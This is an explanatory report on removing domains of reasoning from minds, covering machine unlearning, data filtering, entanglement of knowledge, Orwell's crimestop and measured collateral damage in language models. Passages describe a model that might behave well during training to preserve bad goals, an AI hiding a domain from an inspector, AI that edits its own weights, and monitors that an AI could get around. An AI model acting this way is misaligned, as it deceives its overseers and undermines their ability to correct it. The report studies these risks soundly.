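# Collateral and defensive losses when a mind removes a domain of its own reasoning

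## What it means to remove a domain of reasoning

A domain of reasoning is a body of facts, concepts and inferences that serves one subject or purpose, such as organic chemistry, chess or planning a deception. People usually lose a domain slowly and in part, through disuse, injury or taboo, but a digital mind might lose one overnight and on purpose. A digital mind here means one that runs as software and whose contents someone could in principle read and edit. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already try to remove chosen subjects from their models, often knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. This report covers what else a mind loses when a domain is removed.

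The running example is a digital mind that buys supplies for a hospital. Its operator reads its thoughts and treats any plan to deceive as an offence, even if the mind never carries it out, so the mind removes its own ability to plan deceptions. Some weeks later a supplier sends invoices for equipment that never shipped, along with forged delivery notes and a story about a warehouse fire. A human buyer might ask herself how she would get paid for goods she never sent. The mind cannot follow that question very far, because the answer is a plan to deceive. It may still catch the fraud another way, such as by having someone count the boxes.

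### Why a mind would do this

The motive in the example is fear of punishment. Roman jurists held that nobody should be punished for a thought alone, and courts lost little by accepting this rule because they could not see thoughts. An operator who can read a mind directly has more to gain from breaking it. Some thoughts may even deserve a ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases where an AI does harm merely by thinking, for instance by simulating people in such detail that the simulations suffer. Restraint in action would not prevent this harm, because it happens before the AI acts.

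A mind might also remove a domain of its reasoning because it trusts itself but fears whoever gets hold of it next. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) begin from this worry in *DETER*, which concerns open-weight language models. Anyone can download and retrain these models' weights (the numbers that encode everything a model has learned). A promise to behave is worth little if a stranger can retrain the mind that made it, but restoring missing knowledge would take the stranger at least some work.

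A mind may also remove a domain of reasoning because it distrusts its future self. Something close to this already happens. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later. The model sometimes considers what kind of agent it wants to be and acts accordingly. GLM-5.3 was only choosing its behaviour in what it took to be training, but a mind that reasons this way and can edit itself could go further and remove the reasoning that leads to bad actions.

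### Crimestop

In *1984*, Orwell (1949) imagined a state that gives its citizens the first of these motives. The Thought Police can watch members of the ruling Party at any time without their knowing it. No law lists the thoughts punishable by death, and the police kill people for crimes they might commit later. Because members don't know exactly which thoughts are forbidden, they can't reason safely up to that point and then stop. Instead, they learn crimestop from childhood, a reflex that stops them "at the threshold of any dangerous thought".

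Crimestop, which Orwell sums up in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as "protective stupidity", includes failing to grasp analogies, failing to notice logical errors, misunderstanding the simplest arguments when they tell against the Party, and feeling bored or repelled by any train of thought that might lead to heresy. Analogy and error-checking are general tools, but crimestop weakens them by design, because either could lead a Party member from a permitted thought to a fatal one.

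It is also hard to acquire. Winston Smith, the protagonist, starts practising it in his cell after the police have broken him. He has just had a heretical thought, and although he dismisses it easily, he realises that it should never have occurred to him. So he takes propositions such as "the Party says the earth is flat" and trains himself not to see the arguments against them. This takes great powers of reasoning, since he must use logic delicately at one moment and overlook a crude error at the next.

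In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, somebody still has to follow heretical thoughts. Winston learns that the Thought Police had inferred his every train of thought for seven years, which they could hardly have done if they were unable to think such things themselves. Ordinary members' inability to follow these thoughts does the Party little harm because specialists can follow them. The purchasing mind has no such specialist unless its operator supplies one.

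### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence on real removals comes from language models, which developers first pretrain on an enormous quantity of text. During pretraining, a neural network predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the correct predictions more probable. This lowers the average of −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the true continuation y of a text x. The model learns about subjects such as chemistry or fraud because that knowledge improves its predictions, not because anyone enters the facts individually.

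Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training then turns it into an aligned model, a helpful and well-behaved assistant. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers (further training on much less material), then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that people prefer. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Roughly speaking, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its manners from post-training, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements in what models can do increasingly come from post-training.

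### Four forms of excision

In this report, excision means any change that leaves a mind unable or unwilling to reason within a domain. The mind may never learn the domain, or it may delete it, suppress it, or model it only crudely.

A mind that never learned a domain has no trace of it to recover. Orwell's appendix on Newspeak, the Party's shrinking official language, describes a pure case. Someone raised only on Newspeak would not know that "equal" once had a political sense, just as someone who had never heard of chess would not know the second meanings of "queen" and "rook". The matching practice in language models is data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist to flag documents that might bear on biological threats, then used a small trained classifier to select which of those to remove before pretraining. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation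 used to train the model. A filtered model keeps its general ability to learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how a censor could use alignment methods, notes that information absent from pretraining can therefore return through later instruction or material placed in the prompt.

Deletion removes knowledge that a mind already has. In language models this is called machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen material without retraining it from scratch. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the ideal result as the model that developers would have got by retraining without the forget set, the material the model is meant to lose. The basic method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the true continuations of text in the forget set less probable, the reverse of pretraining. Used alone, this tends to damage the whole model, so researchers usually minimise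 F + λR, where F is the reversed loss on the forget set, R is a penalty for drifting on a retain set of material the model should keep, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Ren and colleagues review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge from a model may work more like suppression. One test is to retrain the model on the removed subject and measure how quickly it recovers. Glarou and Jaggi report that such retraining can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtering the subject out of the pretraining data is more resistant to it. They also alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on medical text. Their model, which had one billion parameters (individual weights), needed over 20 times as much medical retraining as a model with filtering alone before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining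 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small subset of a model's parameters. The developer can prune these before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

A mind that suppresses a domain keeps the knowledge but stops using it. Refusal training is a common example, and some unlearning methods work similarly, by training the model to answer "I don't know" or by scrambling its internal representation of the subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades such defences by the attacker they withstand. Behavioural suppression works against someone who can only send the model ordinary prompts. Withstanding an attacker with full access to the weights would take true forgetting, which is still an open problem. The survey warns that a model may still have knowledge it doesn't reveal. Winston, in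 *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is a suppressed mind. He accepts every doctrine but still hates Big Brother, and although he intends to keep the hatred hidden, he admits it when his interrogator asks.

A mind that models a domain crudely keeps little more than a label for it. In Orwell's Newspeak, the single word "crimethink" covers every idea connected with liberty and equality. Orwell compares the Party member to an ancient Hebrew who knew that other nations worshipped "false gods" without needing to know that these were Baal or Moloch. The Newspeak speaker has coarse recognition, the ability to tell that something belongs to a domain, but lacks fine recognition, the ability to tell what it is within the domain. He can perceive that a thought is heretical but can seldom follow it further. Standard language-model training does not aim at this state, though a leaky filter might produce it by accident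 if it removed the technical papers on a subject and left the news stories that mention it. Epistemic exclusion would produce it deliberately. In this proposed design, an AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, and does not want to do otherwise.

### Collateral and defensive loss

Collateral loss is unintended damage to knowledge or skill outside the removed domain. Defensive loss is a reduced ability to recognise, predict or counter the removed reasoning when others use it. These definitions are less clear when applied to specific cases.

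Suppose a hospital chemist forgets everything about poisons so that she can never make one. When a patient who drank antifreeze by mistake comes in with nausea and failing kidneys, she diagnoses an infection. Her error is a collateral loss, because nobody wanted her to get worse at diagnosis. If the patient's business partner had put the antifreeze in his drink, the same missing fact would have caused a defensive loss as well. The two losses can involve the same fact, but they differ in what the mind needed it for.

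If the removed domain was "poisons" rather than "making poisons", it includes diagnosing a poisoning, and the chemist's error is a result of the removal working as specified. Ren and colleagues want an unlearned model to match one that never saw the forget set and to answer everything outside that set accurately. These goals can conflict. A model that never read about poisons may well be a poor diagnostician, so an unlearned model could match it perfectly and still misdiagnose a patient.

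A pacifist may be able to plan an attack but refuse to carry one out. If asked to protect a village, he can work out where raiders would come from and build the fence there. He has lost none of his ability to defend, and he has not undergone excision as defined above, because he is willing to reason within the domain and declines only to act on it. Another pacifist might find the subject so repugnant that he refuses even to think about it. That refusal is suppression, and while it lasts he is as exposed as a man who cannot think about raids at all, though unlike that man he can change his mind when he sees signs of a raid.

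Developers mostly want a model like the first pacifist. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that for dual-use knowledge, which can serve good or harmful ends, the model's behaviour towards users matters rather than its underlying capabilities. The paper still treats filtering as the safer option because safeguards added after pretraining are not yet robust. The purchasing mind is in a worse position because its operator punishes plans rather than actions, so it would get no credit for showing the first pacifist's restraint.

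A person who never learned what fraud is has lost nothing in the ordinary sense. She has a defensive loss only in comparison with a version of herself who did learn, and for real models that comparison is often missing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* raises this problem with Evo 2, a biological model whose developers kept viral genomes out of its training data. Training Evo 2 on those genomes afterwards improves some of its dangerous abilities, but without an unfiltered version, nobody knows how well it would have done if the genomes had been included originally. Experiments that train both versions are much more informative. A person who never learned what fraud is also still has some defense, because she can notice that she paid for forty beds and received none.

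### From edited models to minds that edit themselves

Outside fiction, researchers and developers made the excisions described so far, choosing what a model should lose and changing it from outside. The purchasing mind edits itself, so evidence from those cases does not automatically apply to it.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes the closest real case. The researchers gave models of four sizes access to their own weights, their graded answers to mathematics problems and 20 trial runs. They blocked all training, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, mainly by correcting its tendency to keep writing until it hit the length limit. This shows that a model can usefully rewrite itself, but the model removed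 no body of knowledge, so the result doesn't measure what such a removal would lose.

The smaller version of the model, with 9 billion parameters, added random noise to parts of itself and tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, where no edit could show a loss. After it submitted its edit, its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero. A mind that removes its ability to reason about deception and then checks only that it no longer plans deceptions makes the same mistake. It would also need to test whether it still understands contracts and can spot forged delivery notes. It would have to write the forgery test before the edit, because composing a convincing forgery takes the ability it is about to remove.

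Another advantage for the models in this experiment was that an intact model judged the altered one. The editor's own weights stayed fixed throughout a session, and each edit affected only the trial runs. This was also true when the largest model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. A mind that edits itself in place loses this advantage. It can't notice what it has lost the ability to think about unless it kept a backup or asked someone else to check.

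Results on edited models apply to a mind that edits itself only if it stores knowledge roughly as present networks do, with many subjects sharing the same weights, and its editing tools are about as imprecise as the researchers'. If the mind could trace its own inferences one by one, it might remove the domain more precisely, and the existing evidence would overstate its losses. If it edited itself in place without testing the edit, the evidence would tend to understate them.

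The motive for a removal also affects how much is removed. A researcher running an unlearning experiment wants to know what else the edit damaged. A mind under threat wants to satisfy an inspector, so it has reason to remove far too much, as crimestop does, or to hide the domain and keep it. Højmark and Newman warn of a version of this hiding, in which a model that thinks about how training will change it could behave well throughout training to preserve bad goals. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

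## Why a domain of reasoning has no clean boundary

According to the entanglement argument, nobody can remove a domain of reasoning and leave the rest of a mind unchanged, because facts inside the domain are linked to facts outside it. On this view, a mind that reasons well about the outside facts will follow those links and rebuild what it lost. So either the domain comes back, or the mind has to reason worse about subjects that nobody meant to touch.

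Two facts are linked if one is evidence about the other. In *What is Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that an event is evidence about something only if the event would happen differently if that thing were different. A machine that beeps for winning and losing lottery numbers alike doesn't help anyone pick numbers. The technical measure is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after learning Y. A forgotten fact X stays forgotten only if everything the mind still knows, taken together, has little mutual information with X.

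### The basement and the number 333

Suppose a homeowner wants an AI that predicts everything except the contents of his basement, where he grows mushrooms. The AI still has to predict his electricity bill, his water use, his orders of straw and the temperature of the kitchen floor. To get these right, it needs some variable for whatever sits under the kitchen, draws power all night and consumes straw. That variable represents the basement's contents, though the AI may never label it "basement".

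If the homeowner deletes the variable, the AI's predictions of his bills get worse, and any training that improves those predictions will tend to bring the variable back. An AI that values accuracy and can edit itself would have its own reason to restore it, so an epistemic exclusion has to cover what the AI wants to know as well as what it knows.

Now suppose that a good mathematician must never find out whether 333 is prime. It isn't, because 3 × 111 = 333, so she has to lose that product. She also has to lose several other routes to the answer:

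- The digit-sum test, by which a number is a multiple of three if its digits add up to one. Here 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.
- The meaning of the numeral. 333 stands for 3 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 1, which is 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).
- The list of primes, in which 331 comes 67th and 337 comes 68th, with nothing between them.
- Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if 333 were prime, dividing 2³³² by 333 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 256.

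The list of products she would have to forget has no end. If she forgets 3 × 111 but remembers that 6 × 111 = 666, she can halve both sides. She can also divide 9 × 111 = 999 by three, or 3k × 111 = 333k by k for any positive whole number k. Another route is to add multiples of three, such as 300 and 33. There are 55 pairs of positive multiples of three that add up to 333, and she would have to forget something about each pair. She could instead forget that two multiples of three always add up to a multiple of three, which is one deletion rather than 55 but damages her arithmetic everywhere.

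She might instead keep her general rules and make an exception for 333. But if she notices that every third number around 333 is a multiple of three and that her rules fail only there, she will know where to look.

### Cutting every route

The same problem arises in ordinary databases. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes software that stores facts and derives others from them. If a user deletes only a derived fact, the software will derive it again. To remove it, the user has to break every justification for it and choose where to break each one.

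*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning in terms of what can still be derived. Let K be the facts a model knows, R the rules for deriving facts from one another, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows. Removing a set of facts U "deeply" unlearns a fact k only if k is absent from Ω(K \ U, R), so that k cannot be derived from what remains. In the paper's example, a model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but can still derive it, because it knows that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. In a knowledge base about 100 invented people, with 48 rules of this kind, unlearning one family relationship could require removing more than ten facts. There was usually a choice of which facts to remove. For more than half the relationships, the researchers' search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, each sufficient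 on its own and containing no unnecessary facts.

Even this rule isn't strictly true, because Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother. Most inferences outside mathematics are uncertain in the same way. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten who runs a company but still associates one person with overseeing its operations, attending its board meetings and signing its executive decisions. None of these clues proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make it likely. The researchers found that even related facts a model held with low confidence could substantially undermine unlearning, so removing only the certain routes to a fact leaves many uncertain ones that still matter.

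Concepts are linked too, because they share parts. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that defines a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If its developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has "big", "striped" and "cat", so anyone can explain to it what a tiger is. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but the model could then no longer reason properly about zebras.

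### Whether a gap spreads like a lie

Yudkowsky's best-known essays on entanglement are about falsehoods. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), a man falsely claims to have been on a business trip, then needs each new lie to protect the one before it. Asked what the trip was about, he invents secret negotiations with a major client. When the questioner offers to ring his boss to thank him, he has to say that the boss is out of the office.

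*Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) describes how this process spreads from facts to the rules of reasoning. To argue plausibly to a biologist that someone designed human beings, a creationist would have to lie about the retina, the brain, the proteins and much else. It is easier to lie about the theory of evolution, and then about what scientists mean by "theory". Yudkowsky also imagines a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for evidence, he replies that beliefs about dragons don't need any. When she explains why beliefs in general need evidence, he has to reject that too. To protect one belief, he damages a rule that he needs for everything else. The mathematician faces the same temptation, since one general rule is easier to give up than 55 particular facts.

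A gap in knowledge should spread less than this. Yudkowsky himself thinks silence carries less of this risk than lying, and the traveller who says "I'd rather not tell you" doesn't have to invent a client or an absent boss. Formal logic gives some support. *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (2021) describes a way of forgetting a term that keeps every conclusion that doesn't mention the term and adds no new ones. A reasoner that forgets penguins in this way keeps its conclusions about birds and flight. A lie, by contrast, adds a premise that leads to more false conclusions.

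But this clean kind of forgetting assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every conclusion it will ever need. Real minds work most things out when the need arises, and the reasoning may then depend on the term that was removed. Forgetting can also erase useful rules. The standard method of forgetting a proposition keeps only what must hold whether the proposition is true or false. *Dual Forgetting Operators* (2023) warns that this is too strong when the proposition appears only among a rule's conditions, because the whole rule then disappears. Suppose the hospital's purchasing mind has the rule "if the supplier may be lying and the order is large, count the boxes". The rule doesn't require a count if the supplier can't be lying, so forgetting that the supplier may be lying removes the rule, and the mind loses a reason to count large orders without acquiring any false belief.

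A gap in knowledge becomes more like a lie when the mind has to defend it. Someone who has never thought about 333 will learn the answer the first time she packs 111 boxes with three pens each. To stay ignorant, she needs a reason to stop before finishing the sum. "I'm not allowed to know this" would be an honest reason, and it might do little harm. Orwell's Party members can't use it, because admitting that a thought is tempting is itself dangerous. They have to rely on crimestop, and its habits spread to other subjects.

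### The behaviorist genie

The most ambitious exclusion of this kind would cover minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment ideas, describes an AI that would understand materials and machines extremely well but would model minds only through an approved class of simple models. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" recalls the psychology of B. F. Skinner, from a time when scientists thought it was not respectable to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

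The restriction was meant to prevent several dangers. An AI with only crude models of people would be unlikely to simulate anyone in enough detail to commit mindcrime, and it would be bad at deceiving or manipulating its programmers. If it also had only a crude model of its own mind, it would find it harder to improve itself repeatedly. It would also not model distant, hostile superintelligences.

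Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) also argue, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI knows a lot about people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and the design looks good to the people checking it. The design is more likely to be good if the AI knows only about transit, because an AI that knows a lot about people may have learned what impresses inspectors.

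The genie's author concedes that the restriction is very severe and rules out several obvious ways of getting an AI to help work out what people want. There may be no class of models of the mind that is both useful and safe, and some other kind of limited AI might be easier to build. One version of the design would need to detect every attempt to model a human, or to model anything that humans partly affect. This is the basement problem on a much larger scale, since humans affect prices, traffic and the layout of every building. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them. They add that abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

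In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, and questioned how much safety they would gain. He argued that if an AI is well behaved until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. His objection is strongest against excluding reasoning about minds to make an AI trustworthy, and weaker against excluding it to prevent mindcrime, where the detailed model of a mind is itself the harm.

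### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A developer could try to enforce an exclusion by listing the information the AI must not have. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* sketches one method. A second network tries to extract forbidden information from the AI's internal representations, and whenever it succeeds, training erases that information from the representations. To avoid ruining the AI's performance, the erasure stops once the AI has no more information about the forbidden subject than a simple model already known to be safe.

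In reply, a commenter objected that the second network needs a very specific definition of what to look for. Without one, the AI will settle on whatever works best without triggering the search. For example, an AI whose censor looks for "basement" can still keep its variable for the thing that eats straw.

The alternative is to list what the AI may know and block everything else. Another commenter thought this would clearly be more reliable, because a developer need not foresee each dangerous topic. Their version would block all knowledge by default, except what is relevant to the permitted domain. But relevance is hard to decide, since the examples used to define a domain may imply one that is too narrow or too broad. Arbital's article considers having people approve each new subject that an AI takes up. Never approving "strategies for manipulating programmers" might then be most of what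 is needed, provided that the AI never gets around the list. But the monitors would have to stay vigilant, and they could hardly keep up with an AI that tried to start modelling humans in a new way every second.

A permitted list blocks the cases nobody thought of, which a forbidden list would let through. This is safer, but it also blocks useful subjects. Neither list removes the links between subjects. If the mathematician is permitted addition and multiplication, she has everything she needs to factor 333. The purchasing mind would need contract law on its permitted list, and it could learn a good deal about misrepresentation from contract law.

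### What makes a domain separable

The main reply to the entanglement argument is that a practical exclusion only has to be good enough. The homeowner may not mind if the AI knows that something under his kitchen uses electricity, as long as it can't tell what, and he may accept slightly worse predictions of his bill. Wei and colleagues allow for imperfect removal in their definition of unlearning. They score how strongly a model's remaining knowledge supports the forgotten fact and count the fact as unlearned if the score is no higher than a chosen limit, γ. The number 333 is an unusually hard case because a single surviving proof settles the question, while most evidence about a basement leaves some doubt.

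Many links are also too weak to use. Yudkowsky calculated that a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but nobody could tell by looking at the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails. He also suggested that a geologist might catch someone who passed off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so geologists couldn't tell the difference.

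A random password is about as separable as knowledge gets. Nothing about its owner helps to predict it, so a mind that deletes every stored copy can't work it out again and loses only access to the account. A cake recipe can be nearly as isolated if the secret is an arbitrary choice, such as the amount of cardamom. But a good chemist may be able to derive a recipe for an explosive from principles that also explain fertiliser.

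Researchers sometimes build this kind of separation into their tests. *GONE* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, checks for side effects using facts that are more than three links away from the forgotten one and of an unrelated type. If a model must forget which award someone won, the test may check that it still knows where the person was born, but not where the award was given. This makes it easier to tell side effects from successful forgetting, but it leaves out the nearby facts, which should suffer if the entanglement argument is right. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds and found that people's jobs, birthplaces and birth years survived better than other family relationships.

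Knowledge that is hard to rebuild may still be hard to separate, because other reasoning may depend on it. The random key to a cipher is as impossible to guess as a password, but a mind that forgets it can no longer read any message written in that cipher. In the simplest case, if p implies q and q implies r, a mind that loses q may no longer see that p leads to r. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes chains of this form to test what happens when a model forgets a middle step. By contrast, almost nothing depends on the fact that 333 isn't prime, but a mind that loses this fact can very easily rebuild it.

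A mind that removes its ability to plan deceptions can easily rebuild it, and much of its other reasoning depends on that ability. If the mind understands what a delivery note leads a buyer to believe, it already has most of what it needs to see how a forged one could be used. Auditors, negotiators and novelists rely on the same understanding, usually without deceiving anyone.

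## How far the damage of unlearning spreads in language models

If the entanglement argument is right, removing one subject from a model should damage others, especially the most closely related ones. Researchers can test this on language models by unlearning a subject from a copy and comparing the copy with the original. The results mostly fit this pattern, but some damage also reaches subjects with no obvious connection to the removed one, and standard tests can miss much of it.

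### How unlearning changes a model

Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent, the reverse of pretraining, to make a model forget a passage about growing mushrooms. The model reads "mushrooms grow well on" and gives the true next word, "straw", a probability of 0.9, so its loss, −log P, is about 0.1. The training software then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Pretraining would use this list to lower the loss. Gradient ascent uses it to raise the loss, by the rule

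θ_new = θ + η∇L

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. After several steps, the probability of "straw" might be 0.1 and the loss about 2.3. The software does the same for every other word in the forget set.

This procedure doesn't specify what the model should predict instead of "straw". It also has no natural end, because −log P keeps growing as P approaches zero, so it can keep changing the weights long after the model has lost the fact.

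Researchers have developed gentler methods. Negative preference optimization treats the forget set as bad answers and pushes the model away from them, with a push that weakens as the model becomes less likely to give them. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on text from the forget set and holds them steady on retained text. UNDIAL trains the model to copy its own earlier predictions, but with the words to be forgotten made less likely.

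### Why neighbouring knowledge moves

All these methods change weights that other knowledge depends on. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) work out the consequences for a very simple model, which describes each item by a list of numbers x and predicts θ · x, where θ is the model's list of weights. The dot stands for the inner product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. When each item's list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers sum to 1, the inner product of two items measures their similarity. It is 1 for identical items and 0 for items at right angles, which have nothing in common.

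Let x_f be the item to forget, y_f its true value and r = θ · x_f − y_f the model's error on it. The squared loss is r², and its gradient is 2r x_f. One step of gradient ascent therefore adds 2ηr x_f to the weights, and the prediction for any other item x_q changes by

2ηr (x_f · x_q).

Only the inner product depends on x_q, so the side effect on each item is proportional to its similarity to the forgotten one.

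For example, suppose the forgotten item is (1, 0), a close neighbour is (0.8, 0.6), a distant item is (0, 1), and the step size is set so that 2ηr = 1. The forgotten item's prediction then changes by 1, the neighbour's by 0.8 and the distant item's by 0.

Further steps make this worse, because each one multiplies the error on the forgotten item by 1 + 2η (for an item of length 1). If that factor is 1.1, the error after 50 steps is more than 100 times its original size, and the neighbour's prediction has moved 0.8 times as far as the forgotten item's. Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model retrained without the forgotten item. When there are many training items, the extra squared error on a retained item is roughly proportional to (x_f · x_q)², so an item half as similar has about a quarter of the extra error.

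A developer could protect the neighbour by allowing only weight changes that leave its prediction alone. This means subtracting the part of the update that points towards the neighbour:

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

The neighbour no longer moves, since 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0. But the forgotten item now moves by only 0.36, and the distant item, which was unaffected before, moves by 0.48 in the opposite direction. If the developer repeats the step until the forgotten item has moved by 1, the distant item moves even farther, by 1.33.

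| Item | Plain ascent | Neighbour protected | Neighbour protected, full forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten (1, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant (0, 1) | 0 | −0.48 | −1.33 |

Protecting the distant item as well would make forgetting impossible. Only two numbers describe each item, so the forgotten item is a combination of the two protected ones. Their predictions therefore fix its prediction, and no edit can change it while keeping both of theirs the same. This is a simple case of the entanglement argument. Real networks describe each item with thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to change one prediction without changing the others, but a developer can still spare the protected items only by using whatever distinguishes the forgotten one.

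### Damage at increasing distances

Language models aren't linear, so the derivation is only a rough guide to what happens when someone edits one. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured the spread of damage directly. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten sets for each of ten topics. They unlearned each set separately in two models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), using gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and UNDIAL.

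The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss on a text. If perplexity doubles, the model gives the true next words about half as much probability as before. Under gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on passages about other topics. For both models and all three methods, the damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on other topics.

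The linear model predicts this order, but it also predicts that an unrelated item will not change, and passages on other topics clearly did. One likely reason is that all English prose shares grammar and common words, so no two passages are exactly at right angles.

Perplexity can exaggerate how much a model loses in practice, so Su and colleagues also gave Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages before and after gradient ascent. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. The edited model still answered 52% of the forget-set questions correctly. The damage to unrelated topics was nearly a third of the intended effect, which is a lot given how little the model forgot.

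The other two methods did much less damage, but they also removed much less. They raised perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its original value. A fair comparison has to set the damage against the amount of forgetting, and Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *What Should LLMs Forget*. They tested methods for making Llama 3 forget facts about public figures, and scored its recall of those facts and of neighbouring ones out of 100.

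Gradient ascent lowered the score on the forgotten facts from 76.9 to 68.4 and the score on neighbouring facts from 87.6 to 79.8, a loss of nearly one point on neighbouring facts for each point of forgetting. Negative preference optimization lowered the forgotten facts to 31.5 and the neighbours to 72.1, a loss of about a third of a point for each point of forgetting. It was more precise, but it did twice as much damage to neighbouring facts because it removed far more of the target facts. A developer who uses a gentler method until the subject is gone may still lose a lot of neighbouring knowledge.

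Xu and colleagues also found that, among the retained items, those closest to the forget set in the model's internal representation lost the most. Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare the results directly with a model that had never seen the forgotten pictures. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove half the training pictures of couches from a classifier that recognised 100 kinds of thing. It then labelled 98.6% of all the retained training pictures correctly, compared with 99.9% for the retrained model. On the remaining couches, however, it scored 66.6%, compared with 99.7%, a loss that barely showed in the average because couches were only one of the 100 kinds.

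Training the model on the retained data as well may not repair all the damage. Dolgova and Stich study a related method, which unlearns items by giving them random labels. They prove that, in a simplified setting, training on all the retained data restores correct predictions for that data, but not necessarily for new items that resemble the forgotten ones. For example, the model might make correct predictions again for the couches on the retain list but still get a couch it has never seen wrong.

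### Losses that standard tests miss

A developer who checks an edited model only with general tests may see almost nothing wrong. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards, even though the forget set didn't contain the answers. They called these losses "knowledge holes".

In one study, a language model wrote questions based on keywords from the forget set and graded the answers from 1 to 10. If a forgotten passage explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After one model unlearned hazardous biology through representation misdirection, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. But 45.7% of its answers to the 105 keyword questions received the lowest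 grade, compared with none of the original model's answers. It could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. Across the four unlearning methods in the study, the share of failed keyword questions ranged from 31.7% to 75.2%, and was highest for a form of gradient ascent.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions that would make the edited model produce gibberish. Some of the questions it found had no obvious connection to the removed subject. On the final question sets, as many as 98.7% of the edited model's answers got the lowest grade. The search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in general, but it does show serious gaps where MMLU had found almost none. The keyword questions are better evidence of how common the gaps are near the forget set, because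 the language model that wrote them had no information about how the edited model would respond.

Filling the holes was difficult. The researchers took a model that had stopped giving harmful answers and retrained it on the holes they had found. It recovered on the keyword questions, but harmful answers returned at a rate of 10% or 90%, depending on the training method, and a new search found new holes. The researchers also added the known holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers from returning, but the share of failed keyword questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds. In the linear example, too, protecting one item moved the damage to another.

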